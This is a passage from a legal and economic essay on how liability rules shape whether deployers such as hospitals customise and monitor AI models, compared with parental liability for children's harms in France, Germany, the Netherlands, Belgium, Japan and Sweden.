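- 7,500 − 1,000 = 6,500 if it customises without monitoring;
- 6,500 − 1,500 = 5,000 if it customises and monitors.

It stops monitoring, and expected harm to patients rises from 1,500 to 4,000.

Raising damages whether or not the hospital monitors would make matters worse. If courts doubled them, the hospital would keep 5,500 without monitoring and 3,500 with it, a wider gap than before. If courts raised them to more than seven and a half times the harm, the hospital would give up the model without ever having had a reason to monitor it. To make monitoring more profitable than not monitoring, courts would have to raise damages only for harm from unmonitored models, and by a factor of more than 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the hospital would keep 5,000 either way.

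Making unmonitored harm easier to trace would also give deployers a reason to monitor. In the example, the hospital monitors once patients can trace more than 62.5% of such harm. This may be more realistic in Europe than raising damages above the victim's loss, since courts there generally award victims no more than they lost. The EU directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects help patients trace harm, but not if they never suspect that the note caused it.

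The perverse effect is strongest when harm is hard to notice. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a company's chatbot often has a copy of the conversation, so the company gains little by not keeping its own. Logs can also help the defendant, for instance by showing that the model listed the blood thinner and a doctor deleted it. In Arlen's argument, monitoring only increases the chance that the firm has to pay for a given wrong. That describes fraud by employees fairly well, but mistakes by software less well.

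### Charging less to those who monitor

Arlen and Kraakman separate preventive measures, which reduce wrongdoing without affecting the chance that the firm gets caught, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. A hospital that cleans its training data is taking a preventive measure, and one that audits old notes is policing. For prevention, they generally favour strict liability, because a firm knows better than a court which precautions will work. For policing, they favour a duty to monitor, under which a firm that monitored properly is not liable, even if its own records reveal wrongdoing.

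In the example, a hospital that is liable only for customising without monitoring would keep 6,500 whether it monitored or not, even if patients could trace only a quarter of unmonitored harm. Damages slightly above the actual loss would therefore make it monitor, whereas constant strict liability would require damages of two and a half times the loss. But patients would again bear the harm that monitoring failed to prevent, and the hospital would train too many models. Arlen and Kraakman therefore proposed mixed regimes, which keep some liability for every firm but make those that monitor pay less.

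One type, which they call sanction-adjusted strict liability, divides the harm by the probability of detection:

*damages* = *h* / *p*.

A hospital that monitors has *p* = 1 and pays 100,000 for each harm, while one that doesn't has *p* = ¼ and pays 400,000 for each harm that a patient traces. Expected damages then equal expected harm in both cases. The hospital keeps 5,000 with monitoring and 3,500 without, so it monitors. The court doesn't have to decide whether the monitoring was good enough, but it must estimate how likely the harm was to come to light. That is hard to judge afterwards, when everyone knows the harm was discovered.

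Under the other type, composite liability, every firm pays a basic amount for the harm it causes, and a firm that neglected its duty to monitor, investigate or report pays much more. The basic amount discourages excessive activity, and the difference between the two amounts gives the firm a reason to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman saw a flawed version of this in the 1991 US federal sentencing guidelines for companies, which reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes. A court would only need to know whether the firm had omitted a further measure that was worth its cost, not the ideal amount of monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman also warn against all-or-nothing discounts. A hospital that expects to fail one duty, for example because staff will not report errors, may neglect the others as well, so Arlen and Kraakman would often reward monitoring and reporting separately.

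The law could also bar claimants and prosecutors from using a firm's monitoring records against it. By the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had some form of this privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman were sceptical, because such a privilege also prevents the authorities from using the records against the employees responsible, and because penalties must be very large to deter a firm if outsiders have to discover all its wrongdoing for themselves.

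Arlen and Kraakman prefer composite liability partly for a reason that applies well to employees but poorly to AI models. Monitoring deters employees only if they believe it will happen, and a strictly liable firm may be tempted to announce checks it never carries out. A duty to monitor makes the announcement credible. Announcing an audit does not change how often a language model leaves out medicines, so monitoring a model helps only if it finds faults and someone corrects them. The hospital therefore has its own reason to monitor, especially if the same fault would otherwise harm later patients. Arlen and Kraakman prefer the simpler sanction-adjusted rule where credibility is not a problem, so that rule may suit software better. Their concern about credibility would still apply to the doctors who are supposed to check the model's notes before signing them.

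### Deployers that cannot pay

None of these rules works on a defendant with too little money. Suppose that a start-up, not the hospital, trains and runs the model, and that it has assets of 30,000. It can lose at most 30,000, however large the harm. If it is always strictly liable and patients can trace every harm, it expects to keep 7,500 − 1,200 = 6,300 without monitoring and 6,500 − 450 = 6,050 with monitoring. It therefore does not monitor, though a firm in the same position with more than 40,000 in assets would.

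If the start-up is liable only when it fails to monitor, the threshold for monitoring falls to 25,000. Monitoring then removes the whole threat of liability rather than only part of it, so even a fairly small threat is enough. Shavell's model leaves out this argument for fault-based rules. A firm's assets also limit what larger damages can achieve. When patients can trace only a quarter of unmonitored harm, courts have to award more than 250,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, and a firm that owns less than that will not be influenced by the part of the award it cannot pay.

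Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes in the United States between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Where damages would use up a firm's assets anyway, they suggest that the authorities inspect its monitoring and penalise failures before anyone gets hurt. Another option is to hold a richer party liable as well. Arlen and Kraakman justify holding companies liable for their employees partly on the ground that employees cannot pay and that companies can often police them more cheaply than the state. A developer that trains the start-up's model on its own servers might be in a similar position, but one that has published its weights cannot monitor the start-up, even though it can pay.

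### What the developer and the deployer can settle between them

A developer and a deployer can use their contract or licence to rearrange who pays for harm. In the earlier example, the hospital is strictly liable only if it customises. Assume now that patients can trace every harm, and that the developer is liable for harm from the model as supplied unless the hospital customises, in which case all of that liability passes to the hospital. The developer then expects to pay 3,000 if the hospital leaves the model alone and nothing if the hospital trains it. Customising and monitoring would cost the hospital only 500 more than using the model as supplied. Any payment between 500 and 3,000 from the developer to the hospital would therefore leave both better off, and the hospital would customise and monitor after all.

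The developer could get the same result by charging 3,000 more to customers who do not modify the model. Raising the price for everyone would not change the hospital's choice. If the developer is not liable for the model as supplied, no bargain with the hospital will lead to customising and monitoring, because together they keep 5,500 from the supplied model and 5,000 from the customised and monitored one. The patients would gain from the change, but they are not part of the negotiation.

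Sharing the damages weakens the hospital's incentive to monitor. If the hospital is always liable but a court or a contract makes the developer pay part of the damages, the hospital monitors only if its own share is above 40%. Below that, monitoring saves it less than the 1,000 it costs. The parties could avoid this by making the developer's contribution conditional on monitoring, provided that the developer can check whether the hospital monitors.

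Contracts also work less well when the buyer cannot judge the product. Shavell shows that the liability rule makes no difference between a seller and its customers if the customers know exactly how risky each seller is, because they will pay more for safety. But if diners know only how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, a restaurant cannot charge more for better hygiene, so without liability it will not improve. Deployers are often in the diners' position when they choose a model. A rule that moved all liability to the modifier could therefore reduce developers' incentive to make the original model safe.

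Control over access also affects investment in customising and monitoring. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models AI agents that act inside a user's account on someone else's platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, the user and the agent's supplier invest too little in adapting the agent and in routines for monitoring it, because the platform can demand a share of the gains once they have spent the money. With an unrestricted right of access they invest more, but the supplier takes too little care over risks that fall on others. Zhang and Xu favour protected access for agents that meet verifiable safety requirements. They study control, not liability, but a hospital whose trained model runs on a developer's servers faces much the same risk. Whatever the law on damages, it may hesitate to spend money on training and monitoring a model that the developer can retire.

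### Two formal models of AI markets

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse how a developer responds when the law puts demands only on the firm that adapts its model. Their model contains minimum safety standards and no liability. A generalist builds a model and brings it to safety level *β*₀. A specialist then adapts it and raises safety to *β*₁. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and the two firms share it. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, with all the constants set to 1 and revenue split equally, their profits are

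- generalist: ½*β*₁ − *β*₀²
- specialist: ½*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach at least 0.4, the generalist can contribute nothing to safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The generalist's profit rises to 0.2, while the specialist's falls to 0.04, which is still enough to keep it in business. Although the requirement is below the level the firms reached without it, the finished product becomes a fifth less safe.

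Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist has this effect under any revenue split that gives both firms a share. A standard cannot backfire if it is at or above the level the firms would have reached without it. Standards for both firms can even raise their profits. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms would not reach this outcome without the standards, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by cutting its effort.

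The backfiring depends on the generalist moving first, knowing that the specialist will fill the gap, and having no competitor the specialist could turn to. It also depends on the standard being fixed. A strictly liable deployer, by contrast, gains from every further reduction in risk, so it would still pay more for a safer model if it could recognise one. A safe harbour is closer to the standard in Laufer's model, because a modifier that has done enough to qualify gains little by doing more. If the requirements are low, developers might leave the modifier to meet them alone.

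In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026), the developer's response works in the opposite direction. The paper starts from a 2024 US federal rule that bars health providers receiving federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI will be for each of two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides whether to consult the AI for each patient. She is liable if the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group. She can avoid this liability by not consulting the AI.

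Suppose, in a simplified version of their set-up, that the AI is right for 90% of disadvantaged patients and is free to consult. Without liability, the physician should use it whenever she is less than 90% sure of the right treatment on her own. If liability costs her as much as a correct treatment is worth each time she follows a wrong recommendation, the AI's 10% error rate counts twice, once for the failed treatment and once for the liability. She should then use the AI only when she is less than 80% sure. The rule is meant to protect disadvantaged patients, but it reduces the help they get from AI.

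If liability rises further, the firm starts to lose business, which gives it a reason to improve the model for the disadvantaged group. At 95% accuracy, the physician would again consult the model whenever she was less than 90% sure. In their full economic model, Luan and colleagues find that use for disadvantaged patients first falls and then rises as liability increases. Beyond some point, the firm switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this form of liability. They also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the firm may comply largely by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group.

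The recovery depends on a developer that earns money from the physician's use of its model and can redesign it in response. Someone who publishes free weights has much less reason to react, and a hospital that uses them might see only the fall. Luan and colleagues also assume that the physician knows how accurate the AI is for each group, and they leave out malpractice. If a court could also find a physician negligent for ignoring a good AI, avoiding it would no longer protect the physician from liability. Nobody in their model trains the AI after release, so they also leave out the option a hospital might have to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group with its own records.

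### What the models take as given

Whether liability leads the hospital to supervise better or to withdraw depends on how much value further training adds, how much harm monitoring prevents, and what share of harm patients can trace with and without monitoring. Theory cannot supply these quantities, and reasonable guesses about them could support either prediction.

The economic models also treat an organisation as a single calculating person. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of large companies bear much of the burden of prevention without paying the damages themselves, which weakens every form of corporate liability. A manager at a public hospital may care more about a scandal than about an expected loss of €1,500. Courts also make mistakes, and a hospital unsure how much monitoring they will require may do too much or too little. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate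 Crime*, add that law also deters by expressing social condemnation. If hospitals came to see unmonitored AI models as disgraceful, they might monitor even when monitoring costs more than it saves them. Laboratory experiments have tested some of these predictions, and Sweden's move from fault-based to strict liability for parents offers a test outside the laboratory.

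## How strict and fault-based liability of parents work

Parents, like a hospital that trains an AI model, shape behaviour they cannot fully predict. Lawmakers have long disagreed about how much of the resulting harm parents should pay for, mostly in cases where the parents were careful. France makes careful parents pay (strict liability), while Germany exempts parents who can prove they were careful (fault-based liability). The Netherlands and Belgium apply one rule or the other depending on the child's age, and Sweden has switched from fault-based to strict liability.

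### France: careful parents pay too

French courts used to presume that when a child caused harm, the parents had supervised or raised the child badly. Parents could defend themselves by proving the opposite, but according to Jourdain (1997), in *Responsabilité du fait des mineurs*, by the 1990s courts rejected this defence in the great majority of cases, and some held that a child's misconduct was itself proof of the parents' fault.

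France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, then abolished the defence in *Bertrand v. Domingues* (1997). In May 1989, twelve-year-old Sébastien Bertrand rode his bicycle onto a main road in front of a motorcyclist, who was injured in the collision. The boy's father argued that the lower court should have asked whether he had supervised his son properly. The Cour de cassation replied that the lower court had no need to, because only fault by the victim or force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, could free him from liability.

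In its 2001 *Levert* ruling, the court held that the child need not have done anything wrong either. It is enough that the child directly caused the harm. The Cour de cassation (2002) confirmed this in two cases, one about a pupil who lost his balance during sports training and kicked a classmate in the head as he fell. Jourdain had already objected to this idea in 1997. It makes parents more strictly liable than employers, who pay only if their employee was at fault, and it compensates victims who would get nothing if an adult had caused the same harm without fault.

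The harder question in France has been which parent is liable. The Civil Code made parents liable for children "living with them", and courts interpreted this broadly. Parents remained liable while their child was at school, at a care centre or, in one case, with a grandmother for twelve years. But if the parents had separated, only the parent with whom a judge had ordered the child to live was strictly liable. The other parent was liable only if the victim could prove that this parent had been careless, even when the harm happened during a visit to them.

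This rule came close to basing liability on involvement, because it fell on the parent who did most of the daily work of raising the child. Scattolin (2025), in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*, reports that many French scholars thought the rule unfair, particularly to mothers, and suggests that it may have made visiting parents feel less responsible. That is an argument about principle, and it does not show whether any parent sought less custody because of the rule.

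The Cour de cassation (2024) dropped the requirement that a child live with a parent for that parent to be liable. The case concerned a boy who had set fire to woodland. His parents were divorced and he lived with his mother, so the appeal court had held that his father was not liable. The Cour de cassation reversed this. Parents who share parental authority are now jointly liable wherever the child lives, until a court or public authority entrusts the child to someone else. Parliament put the same rule into the Civil Code a year later with *LOI no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025), which also states that the liability is strict.

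In most families an insurer pays the damages. French home insurance usually includes liability cover for the whole household, and the Insurance Code requires the insurer to cover the parents' liability however serious the child's fault, even if the child committed a deliberate crime. Jourdain thought such insurance made strict liability easier to accept and wanted the insurance to be compulsory. Scattolin objects that it leaves parents hardly feeling the cost.

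The 2025 law tries to correct this by letting the insurer reclaim up to €7,500 from a parent, but only if the parent has a final criminal conviction for seriously neglecting parental duties, for conduct linked to the harm. Scattolin doubts that it will achieve much. Juvenile crime has many causes, so a direct link to the parent's failings will be hard to prove. Insurers don't have to claim the money, and many of the families concerned are poor. Some members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had proposed exempting parents who tried to prevent their child's offence, but the final law has no such exception. French parents therefore have little financial reason to supervise more closely, beyond any change an insurer might make to their premiums, although the liability rule compensates victims well.

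### Germany: parents must prove that they were careful

Section 832 of the German Civil Code presumes that the parents neglected their duty to supervise and that this neglect caused the harm, according to *Examenskurs Privatrecht*, a Universität Würzburg course for law students. Parents avoid liability if they disprove either presumption. The victim has to show that the child unlawfully caused the harm, but not that the child was at fault.

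The amount of supervision the law expects depends on the child's age and character, and on how well the upbringing has gone so far. Children of eight or nine must be free to play outside where their parents cannot step in at once, because closer control would hold back their development. In one of the course's cases, a boy told his parents that he was going cycling and then playing in the garden, but he got into an oil store and damaged someone's property. His parents were not liable because they knew roughly what he was doing, had no particular reason to forbid him to enter the store, and did not have to question him when he came home. They would have had to question him if he had smelled strongly of smoke.

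German courts apply the same reasoning to the internet. In *Morpheus* (2012), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided the case of a 13-year-old who had shared 1,147 songs online. According to AP's *Germany* (2012), a lower court had ordered his parents to pay the music companies almost €5,400. The BGH cleared them because they had told their son that file sharing was illegal and had forbidden it. Parents of a normally developed child who generally obeys meet their duty by doing this. They have to check the computer or restrict access only once they have concrete signs that the child is disobeying.

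Parents who hand a child to a childminder or school pass on most of the supervision, and anyone who takes it over by contract faces the same presumptions under section 832. The parents must still choose someone suitable and warn that person about any dangerous habits they know the child has. Parents don't have to buy liability insurance, and a policy pays only what the family legally owes. If the parents were careful, their insurer can refuse the claim on their behalf, and the victim may then be able to sue only the child.

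### Rules that change with age, and Japan's football case

Under Article 6:169 of the Dutch Civil Code, parents are strictly liable for what a child under 14 does, provided that the same act by someone older would have been a legal wrong. If the child is 14 or 15, the law presumes that the parents are at fault, but they are not liable if they cannot be blamed for failing to prevent the act. Once the child is 16, the victim must prove that the parents themselves were careless. Strict liability thus covers the ages at which Dutch law does not hold children liable themselves. Liability comes with parental authority, so it does not end when the child is at school.

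Belgium used to presume that parents were at fault for harm caused by minors of any age. Since Book 6 of its new Civil Code came into force on 1 January 2025, parents have been strictly liable for harm caused by children under 16. Parents of 16- and 17-year-olds can still avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. Unlike in France, strict liability requires a fault by the child or some other ground that would make the child liable. In the Netherlands and Belgium, voluntary family insurance policies usually pay.

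Japan kept presumed fault but applied it so severely that it resembled strict liability. Article 714 of its Civil Code makes parents liable for harm caused by a child too immature to understand legal responsibility, unless they fulfilled their duty to supervise or the harm would have happened anyway. In 2004 an eleven-year-old boy was practising free kicks in a school playground after lessons when his ball went over the gate and into the road. A motorcyclist in his eighties swerved to avoid it, broke his leg and died the following year. An appeal court ordered the parents to pay about ¥11.8 million. The Supreme Court overturned this in April 2015 because kicking a ball at a goal in a playground is not normally dangerous, the parents had given their son an ordinary upbringing, and they had no particular reason to foresee the accident.

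French and Japanese judges both started with a defence for parents that existed in law but nearly always failed. French judges responded by dropping it, while Japanese judges revived it. Oddly, Japan's Article 714 stops applying once a child is mature enough to be liable, at around twelve. The victim then has to prove the parents' own negligence or sue the child, who probably can't pay unless the family is insured.

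### A twelve-year-old on a bicycle

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl rides her bicycle too fast along the pavement while her parents are at work. She hits a pedestrian, who breaks a hip and loses €40,000 in treatment costs and earnings. Her parents have taught her the traffic rules, her bicycle is in good order, and she has never done anything like this before.

In France the pedestrian needs to prove only that the girl caused the injury. The parents owe €40,000, and the household insurer pays it. The result is the same in the Netherlands, although the pedestrian must also show that the girl's riding would have been wrongful if she had been older. In Germany the parents would have to produce evidence of the lessons, the bicycle and her good record, and would probably win if they did. The pedestrian could then sue the girl herself, because German law holds children of her age liable if they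 can understand that they are doing wrong.

Small changes to the story separate the three countries further:

| What happened while the parents were at work | France | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rode carelessly, and they had no warning | Parents pay | Parents probably escape | Parents pay |
| She rode carelessly, and they had ignored neighbours' complaints about it | Parents pay | Parents pay | Parents pay |
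| She tripped while walking and fell against the pedestrian, without being careless | Parents pay | Parents escape | Parents escape |
| She was 15, rode carelessly, and they had no warning | Parents pay | Parents probably escape | Parents escape if they can show that they were not to blame |

For a twelve-year-old, the neighbours' complaints affect the parents' liability only in Germany. German parents therefore have a reason to act on complaints, though cynical parents also have a reason to avoid hearing them. Under the French rule, parents gain nothing by staying unaware of complaints, but insurance removes most of the benefit of finding out about them.

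### How a deployer differs from a parent

A French parent cannot reduce this liability by being less involved with the child, because it comes with parental authority and applies equally to absent and attentive parents. A hospital, by contrast, can avoid a modifier's liability under the EU directive by leaving the model as supplied. Hardly anyone decides against having children because of the law of damages, and once they have a child, parents have no equivalent of going back to the supplied model. Evidence about parents can therefore help show how liability affects care, but it reveals very little about whether deployers would stop customising models. Even if strict liability did no harm among parents, it might still prevent a good deal of useful training.

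The freedom parents give a child is their closest equivalent to a level of activity. German courts deliberately protect that freedom because children need to play unsupervised to learn how to behave. A hospital that trains fewer models may also lose something valuable, but no court has yet treated further training as something the standard of care should protect.

The profit motive makes strict liability fairer for deployers than for parents. Jourdain notes that employers pay for their employees' mistakes partly because they profit from the employees' work, a reason that does not apply to parents. He still supported strict liability for parents because they create a risk, have authority over the child, and can prevent accidents and insure against them. These reasons also apply to a software firm that trains and sells a model, and the firm makes money as well. But because it trains models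 for profit, the firm, unlike parents, will stop when the expected damages exceed the gain.

A hospital can also test a new version of the model on a thousand old records before any patient depends on it. If the version leaves out medicines, the hospital can return to the previous one, provided it still has access to it. Parents cannot experiment on a copy of their child. The *Morpheus* standard is therefore much too lenient for a hospital. Telling a language model not to omit blood thinners is a weak precaution if nobody checks whether its notes include them. Reading the notes does not hinder the model's development, though it may raise questions about patients' privacy.

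A second consequence of testing favours a fault-based rule. The French defence failed partly because parents could rarely prove a good upbringing. A hospital can produce dated test results, and an expert can judge whether they covered the right things. Presumed fault may therefore work better for models than it did for French children. A hospital that seemed careful would still escape liability for some harm from side effects on tasks it had not thought to test.

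Unlike a child, the hospital's model has a developer, which is usually still in business and may know of faults that the hospital cannot see. This is a reason not to move all liability to the modifier. The developer and the hospital could instead be treated like separated parents under the French rule, who are both liable to the victim and settle the shares between themselves. This rule suits a developer that trains the model on its own servers better than one that has published the weights, which has no more control over the model than a parent who has lost custody has over a child. For a developer that has published the weights, the German rule on handing over a child seems more suitable. The developer would have to warn the hospital about the failures it knew of, but not supervise the hospital's later training.

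Dutch and Belgian law ease the burden on parents as a child becomes more independent, partly because an older child can be personally liable. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution would instead have increased the trainer's responsibility as the machine's autonomy and training increased. That makes sense because a machine does not come of age and has no money of its own. If the trainer's liability eased over time as a parent's does in Dutch law, the patient would have no one to sue.

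### Objections to the child analogy

Lawrence Lessig used the comparison with children to argue for a limit on the maker's responsibility. In a 2022 essay on free speech that Hilbert quotes, he wrote that a programmer may start a system off as parents do, but "at some point, the speech is no longer the programmer's". Lessig was writing about constitutional protection for speech, not damages, and Hilbert replies that responsibility remains as long as the system carries traces of the programmer's intent. For post-deployment training, Lessig's point is most useful to developers, who could argue that they no longer control the model and that someone else now trains it.

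It is also unclear who the parent is. Hilbert divides the making of an AI system into layers and compares each to a part of child-rearing. The developer's choice of objective corresponds to the parents' language and values, and its training of the model to upbringing and schooling. The deployer, who writes instructions and picks the audience, corresponds to a school or club with its own rules. On this view, the French rule would make the developer liable, since parents in France remain liable while their child is at school. But a hospital that trains a model also does some of the upbringing, and Hilbert would shift liability towards a deployer that removes the developer's safeguards. The analogy does not settle who is liable when a modifier has done only a little of the training, which is the usual case.

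An animal may be a better comparison than a child, because nobody expects it to become a responsible adult. Hilbert mentions that people who keep wild animals are strictly liable. In German law, according to the Universität Würzburg course, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable, but the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving they took care. This counts against the argument from profit, since the milder rule applies to people who keep animals for their livelihood.

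The course also covers a case in which riders on hired horses galloped up too close to another horse, whose rider broke his thigh. The riders were not the horses' keepers, because they had the horses only briefly and only the stable could decide what happened to the animals, including whether they lived. But the riders had taken over supervision, so the law presumed they were at fault. A hospital that uses a hosted model, which the developer can retire, is much like the riders. A hospital that downloads the weights, trains them and can delete them looks more like a keeper. Because it uses the model for work, it would not be liable under German animal law if it could prove that it had been careful.

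## Sweden's change from fault-based to strict liability of parents

Since 1 September 2010, Swedish parents have had to pay for some of the harm their children cause through crime, even if they supervised them properly. In principle, comparing Swedish families before and after that date can show whether parents began to watch their children more closely and whether the children broke the law less often. A comparison between France and Germany reveals little about how parents respond to liability, because the two countries also differ in insurance, schooling and much else.

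### The old rule and the new one

*Ett skärpt skadeståndsansvar för vårdnadshavare* (Regeringen, 2010), the Swedish government's bill, sets out both the fault-based rule and the strict one. Under the fault-based rule, parents were liable only for their own carelessness. A victim had to prove that a parent had failed to supervise the child or take other suitable measures, and that this failure had caused the harm. Courts had seldom held a parent liable on this basis. In the 1990s Parliament added to the Parental Code an explicit duty to prevent children from harming others, but by 2010 the government doubted that this had made much practical difference.

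Under the new rule, parents with custody of a child under 18 must pay for personal injury, property damage and serious violations of a person's integrity that the child causes through a crime. A child under 15 cannot be punished in Sweden, but the child's act can still count as a crime for this purpose. Unlike French parents, Swedish parents owe nothing under this rule for a pure accident.

The rule also has a cap, which is a fifth of the "price base amount", a figure that Sweden sets each year and uses in its social insurance system. In 2025 the cap was

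58,800 / 5 = 11,760 kronor.

The cap applies to each harmful event, and two parents with joint custody share it. If their son smashes one shop window on Monday and another on Friday, they can owe up to 23,520 kronor in total. The old fault-based rule also remains in force, so careless parents are still liable without limit. This combination is formally close to the composite liability that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies, but the unlimited liability was a weak threat because victims could rarely prove neglect.

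The government also considered presumed fault, the German solution, but rejected it because it feared more lawsuits. Parents and children might blame each other in these lawsuits, and judges would have to assess how people bring up their children. Under strict liability, a court only has to decide whether the child is liable.

### What the government expected

The bill relied on research that links youth crime to parents who do not react when a child shoplifts or skips school, or do not keep track of when the child comes home. The government hoped that parents with money at stake would react more clearly to a first theft and take more interest in whom their children met in the evenings. It also thought the law would help parents in arguments at home, since they could demand to know more, given that they might have to pay.

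The justice minister, Beatrice Ask, said in an interview quoted in The Local's *'Make parents pay for children's crimes'* (2009) that a mother could not say "I had no idea", because people expect parents to keep a closer eye on their children. The government was then considering a maximum payment of about 8,000 kronor, a modest sum that Ask thought was large enough to signal to parents that the matter was their responsibility.

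*Ungdomsbrottslighet* (Bothen and Tauriainen, 2017), a study of 1,324 Swedish boys and girls aged 13 to 17, found that those whose parents knew more about their activities committed fewer crimes. The link was especially important among those who had already been in contact with social services. This does not prove that parents' knowledge prevents crime, since teenagers who steal have good reason to hide it from their parents. The study also found that teenagers who told their parents things voluntarily offended less. That complicates the government's theory, because a rule that makes parents ask more questions may also make children more reluctant to answer them.

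The government had no comparable evidence that the threat of damages changes what parents do. It conceded that nobody could measure the effect with much precision, and said it was relying instead on political and more general considerations. Many of the bodies it consulted objected for this reason, among them the parliamentary ombudsmen, the prosecution authority, the bar association and the universities of Uppsala, Lund and Stockholm. Lagrådet, the council that examines bills before they go to Parliament, also doubted that the reform would reduce youth crime, but did not oppose it.

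An earlier government had rejected strict liability in the 1990s because it believed that most parents already took responsibility for their children and paid for the damage their children caused. It also believed that parents in families with serious social problems were unlikely to take notice of a financial liability or be able to meet it. If both claims are true, the rule changes little in either group, and any effect has to come from the families in between.

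Two public bodies did not object to the reform at the time but later criticised it: Brottsförebyggande rådet (Brå), the national crime prevention council, and the Crime Victim Authority, which pays state compensation to victims. Their criticism is therefore hard to dismiss as a continuation of earlier opposition.

### How much parents stand to lose

In 2010 nobody knew whether insurers would cover the new liability, and the government recognised that insurance could weaken its preventive effect. According to Utredningen om ersättningsregler med brottsoffret i fokus (2025), a government inquiry into compensation for victims of crime, home insurance policies now generally exclude this liability. Swedish parents therefore pay the damages themselves, which makes Sweden a better test of the deterrent effect than France.

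But the expected cost is tiny for most families. Suppose that a couple believe there is a 2% chance in any year that their daughter will commit a crime for which they have to pay the maximum, and that closer supervision would halve it. Supervising her more closely then saves them

0.01 × 11,760 ≈ 118 kronor a year.

Parents who don't already supervise a teenager for her own sake are unlikely to start in order to save the price of a lunch. They can owe more if a child offends repeatedly, because the cap applies separately to each event. The financial pressure is therefore greatest on parents who have already lost much of their influence over the child.

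A case that reached the Supreme Court in 2015 shows how the sums can add up. Over three days in December 2012, a 15-year-old girl used Instagram to commit gross defamation against a number of people. Her mother, who had sole custody, owed 8,800 kronor to each of 15 victims, or 132,000 kronor in all. The girl had moved to her father's home the month before, after quarrels with her mother that were partly about rules. Her mother had gone there to fetch her, called the police when an argument broke out, and asked social services the next day for help getting her home. Social services saw no grounds for taking the girl into care.

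The mother asked the court to reduce the damages. Swedish law allows this if it would be manifestly unreasonable to make a parent pay, given the parent's relationship with the child or special measures the parent took to prevent crime. The Supreme Court refused, holding that she had not been cut off from her daughter's life for long enough and that her efforts did not go beyond the ordinary duty of supervision. It also declined to reduce the damages under the general rule for people who cannot afford them, partly because it had no detailed information about her finances.

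The new liability depends on custody, so the mother was liable even though the girl was living with her father. While the reform was being prepared, a district court and the National Board of Health and Welfare proposed making the parent who looked after the child liable instead. The government rejected this because it wanted parents with custody to take long-term responsibility and foresaw disputes about who had been in charge on a given day.

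The 2025 inquiry reviewed judgments from 2021 to 2023 and found only 46 cases in which courts had reduced the damages. In 36 of them, the child lived in an institution or foster home. In seven, the parents had worked with social services or others over a long period and gone beyond their ordinary duty, and in two the reason was the parent's poor finances. The search was manual, so the count may not be exact, but the inquiry notes that courts refused reductions far more often than they granted them. In other cases, courts treated contact with social services and attending counselling with the child as part of normal parenting.

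This exception for effort is a kind of safe harbour, but very few parents qualify for it. For most, extra supervision reduces their liability only if it prevents a crime. Under a rule like this, a hospital that documented its tests could not count on much leniency, because the court would expect careful testing anyway.

### Parents at police interviews and in court

The first substantial evidence about parents' reactions came from *Vårdnadshavare i förhör och huvudförhandling* (Westlund and Merenius 2014), a study for Brå of how often parents attend police interviews and trials when their 15- to 17-year-old children are suspected of crimes, and what difference their presence makes. Westlund and Merenius went through just over 400 police investigation files, collected nearly 800 questionnaires from police officers, lawyers, judges and social workers, and interviewed 24 members of these professions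 and seven convicted young people.

According to the files, a parent, usually the mother, attended the first police interview in half the cases and the second in 40%, and attendance fell further in later interviews. Attendance was much higher in court, where judges and lawyers estimated that at least one parent was present in four of their five most recent youth cases.

In questionnaires and interviews, members of all four professions criticised the parents' new liability as ineffective and counterproductive. One problem was that parents may have a reason to stay away from police interviews and court hearings, because the authorities can serve a claim on them there. Another was that parents become informal parties to their child's case. If the court convicts the child, the parents may have to pay, which can make them less inclined to encourage the child to tell the truth.

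Swedish procedure makes the first complaint plausible. Victims normally claim damages as part of the criminal trial, where the prosecutor can present the claim for them. Before a court can order the parents to pay, they must have received the claim and had reasonable time to respond. Courts have sometimes applied this requirement generously to victims, as in a 2023 case where a parent received the claim about half an hour before the hearing. But if the parents have not received the claim and do not appear, the court may separate it from the trial. The victim must then pursue it as an ordinary civil case, without the prosecutor's help. Some victims will presumably decide that the sums involved do not justify the effort.

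A parent who comes to court is thus easier to hold liable than one who doesn't, and because liability is joint, that parent may have to pay the whole sum. The law bases liability on custody, which parents cannot easily give up, but in practice liability also depends partly on whether they come to court. In the economic theory of liability, liability can similarly discourage monitoring, though the parents here avoid the legal process and not necessarily the child.

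It is unknown how many parents stayed away because of the rule. Westlund and Merenius found that the most common obstacles were practical, such as work or younger children at home. Sometimes the young person did not want a parent there, or the police kept the parent out. Some parents of persistent offenders seemed exhausted by their dealings with the authorities. The attendance figures cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether attendance fell after 2010. The high attendance in court suggests that most parents did not stay away.

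The effect on honesty is equally difficult to isolate. Professionals said that young people speak less freely when a parent is in the room, which can happen whether or not the parent is liable. A boy may have told a different story at home, for example. The young interviewees spoke of shame and of fear of what their parents would say. Liability may add to this reluctance, which would exist without it.

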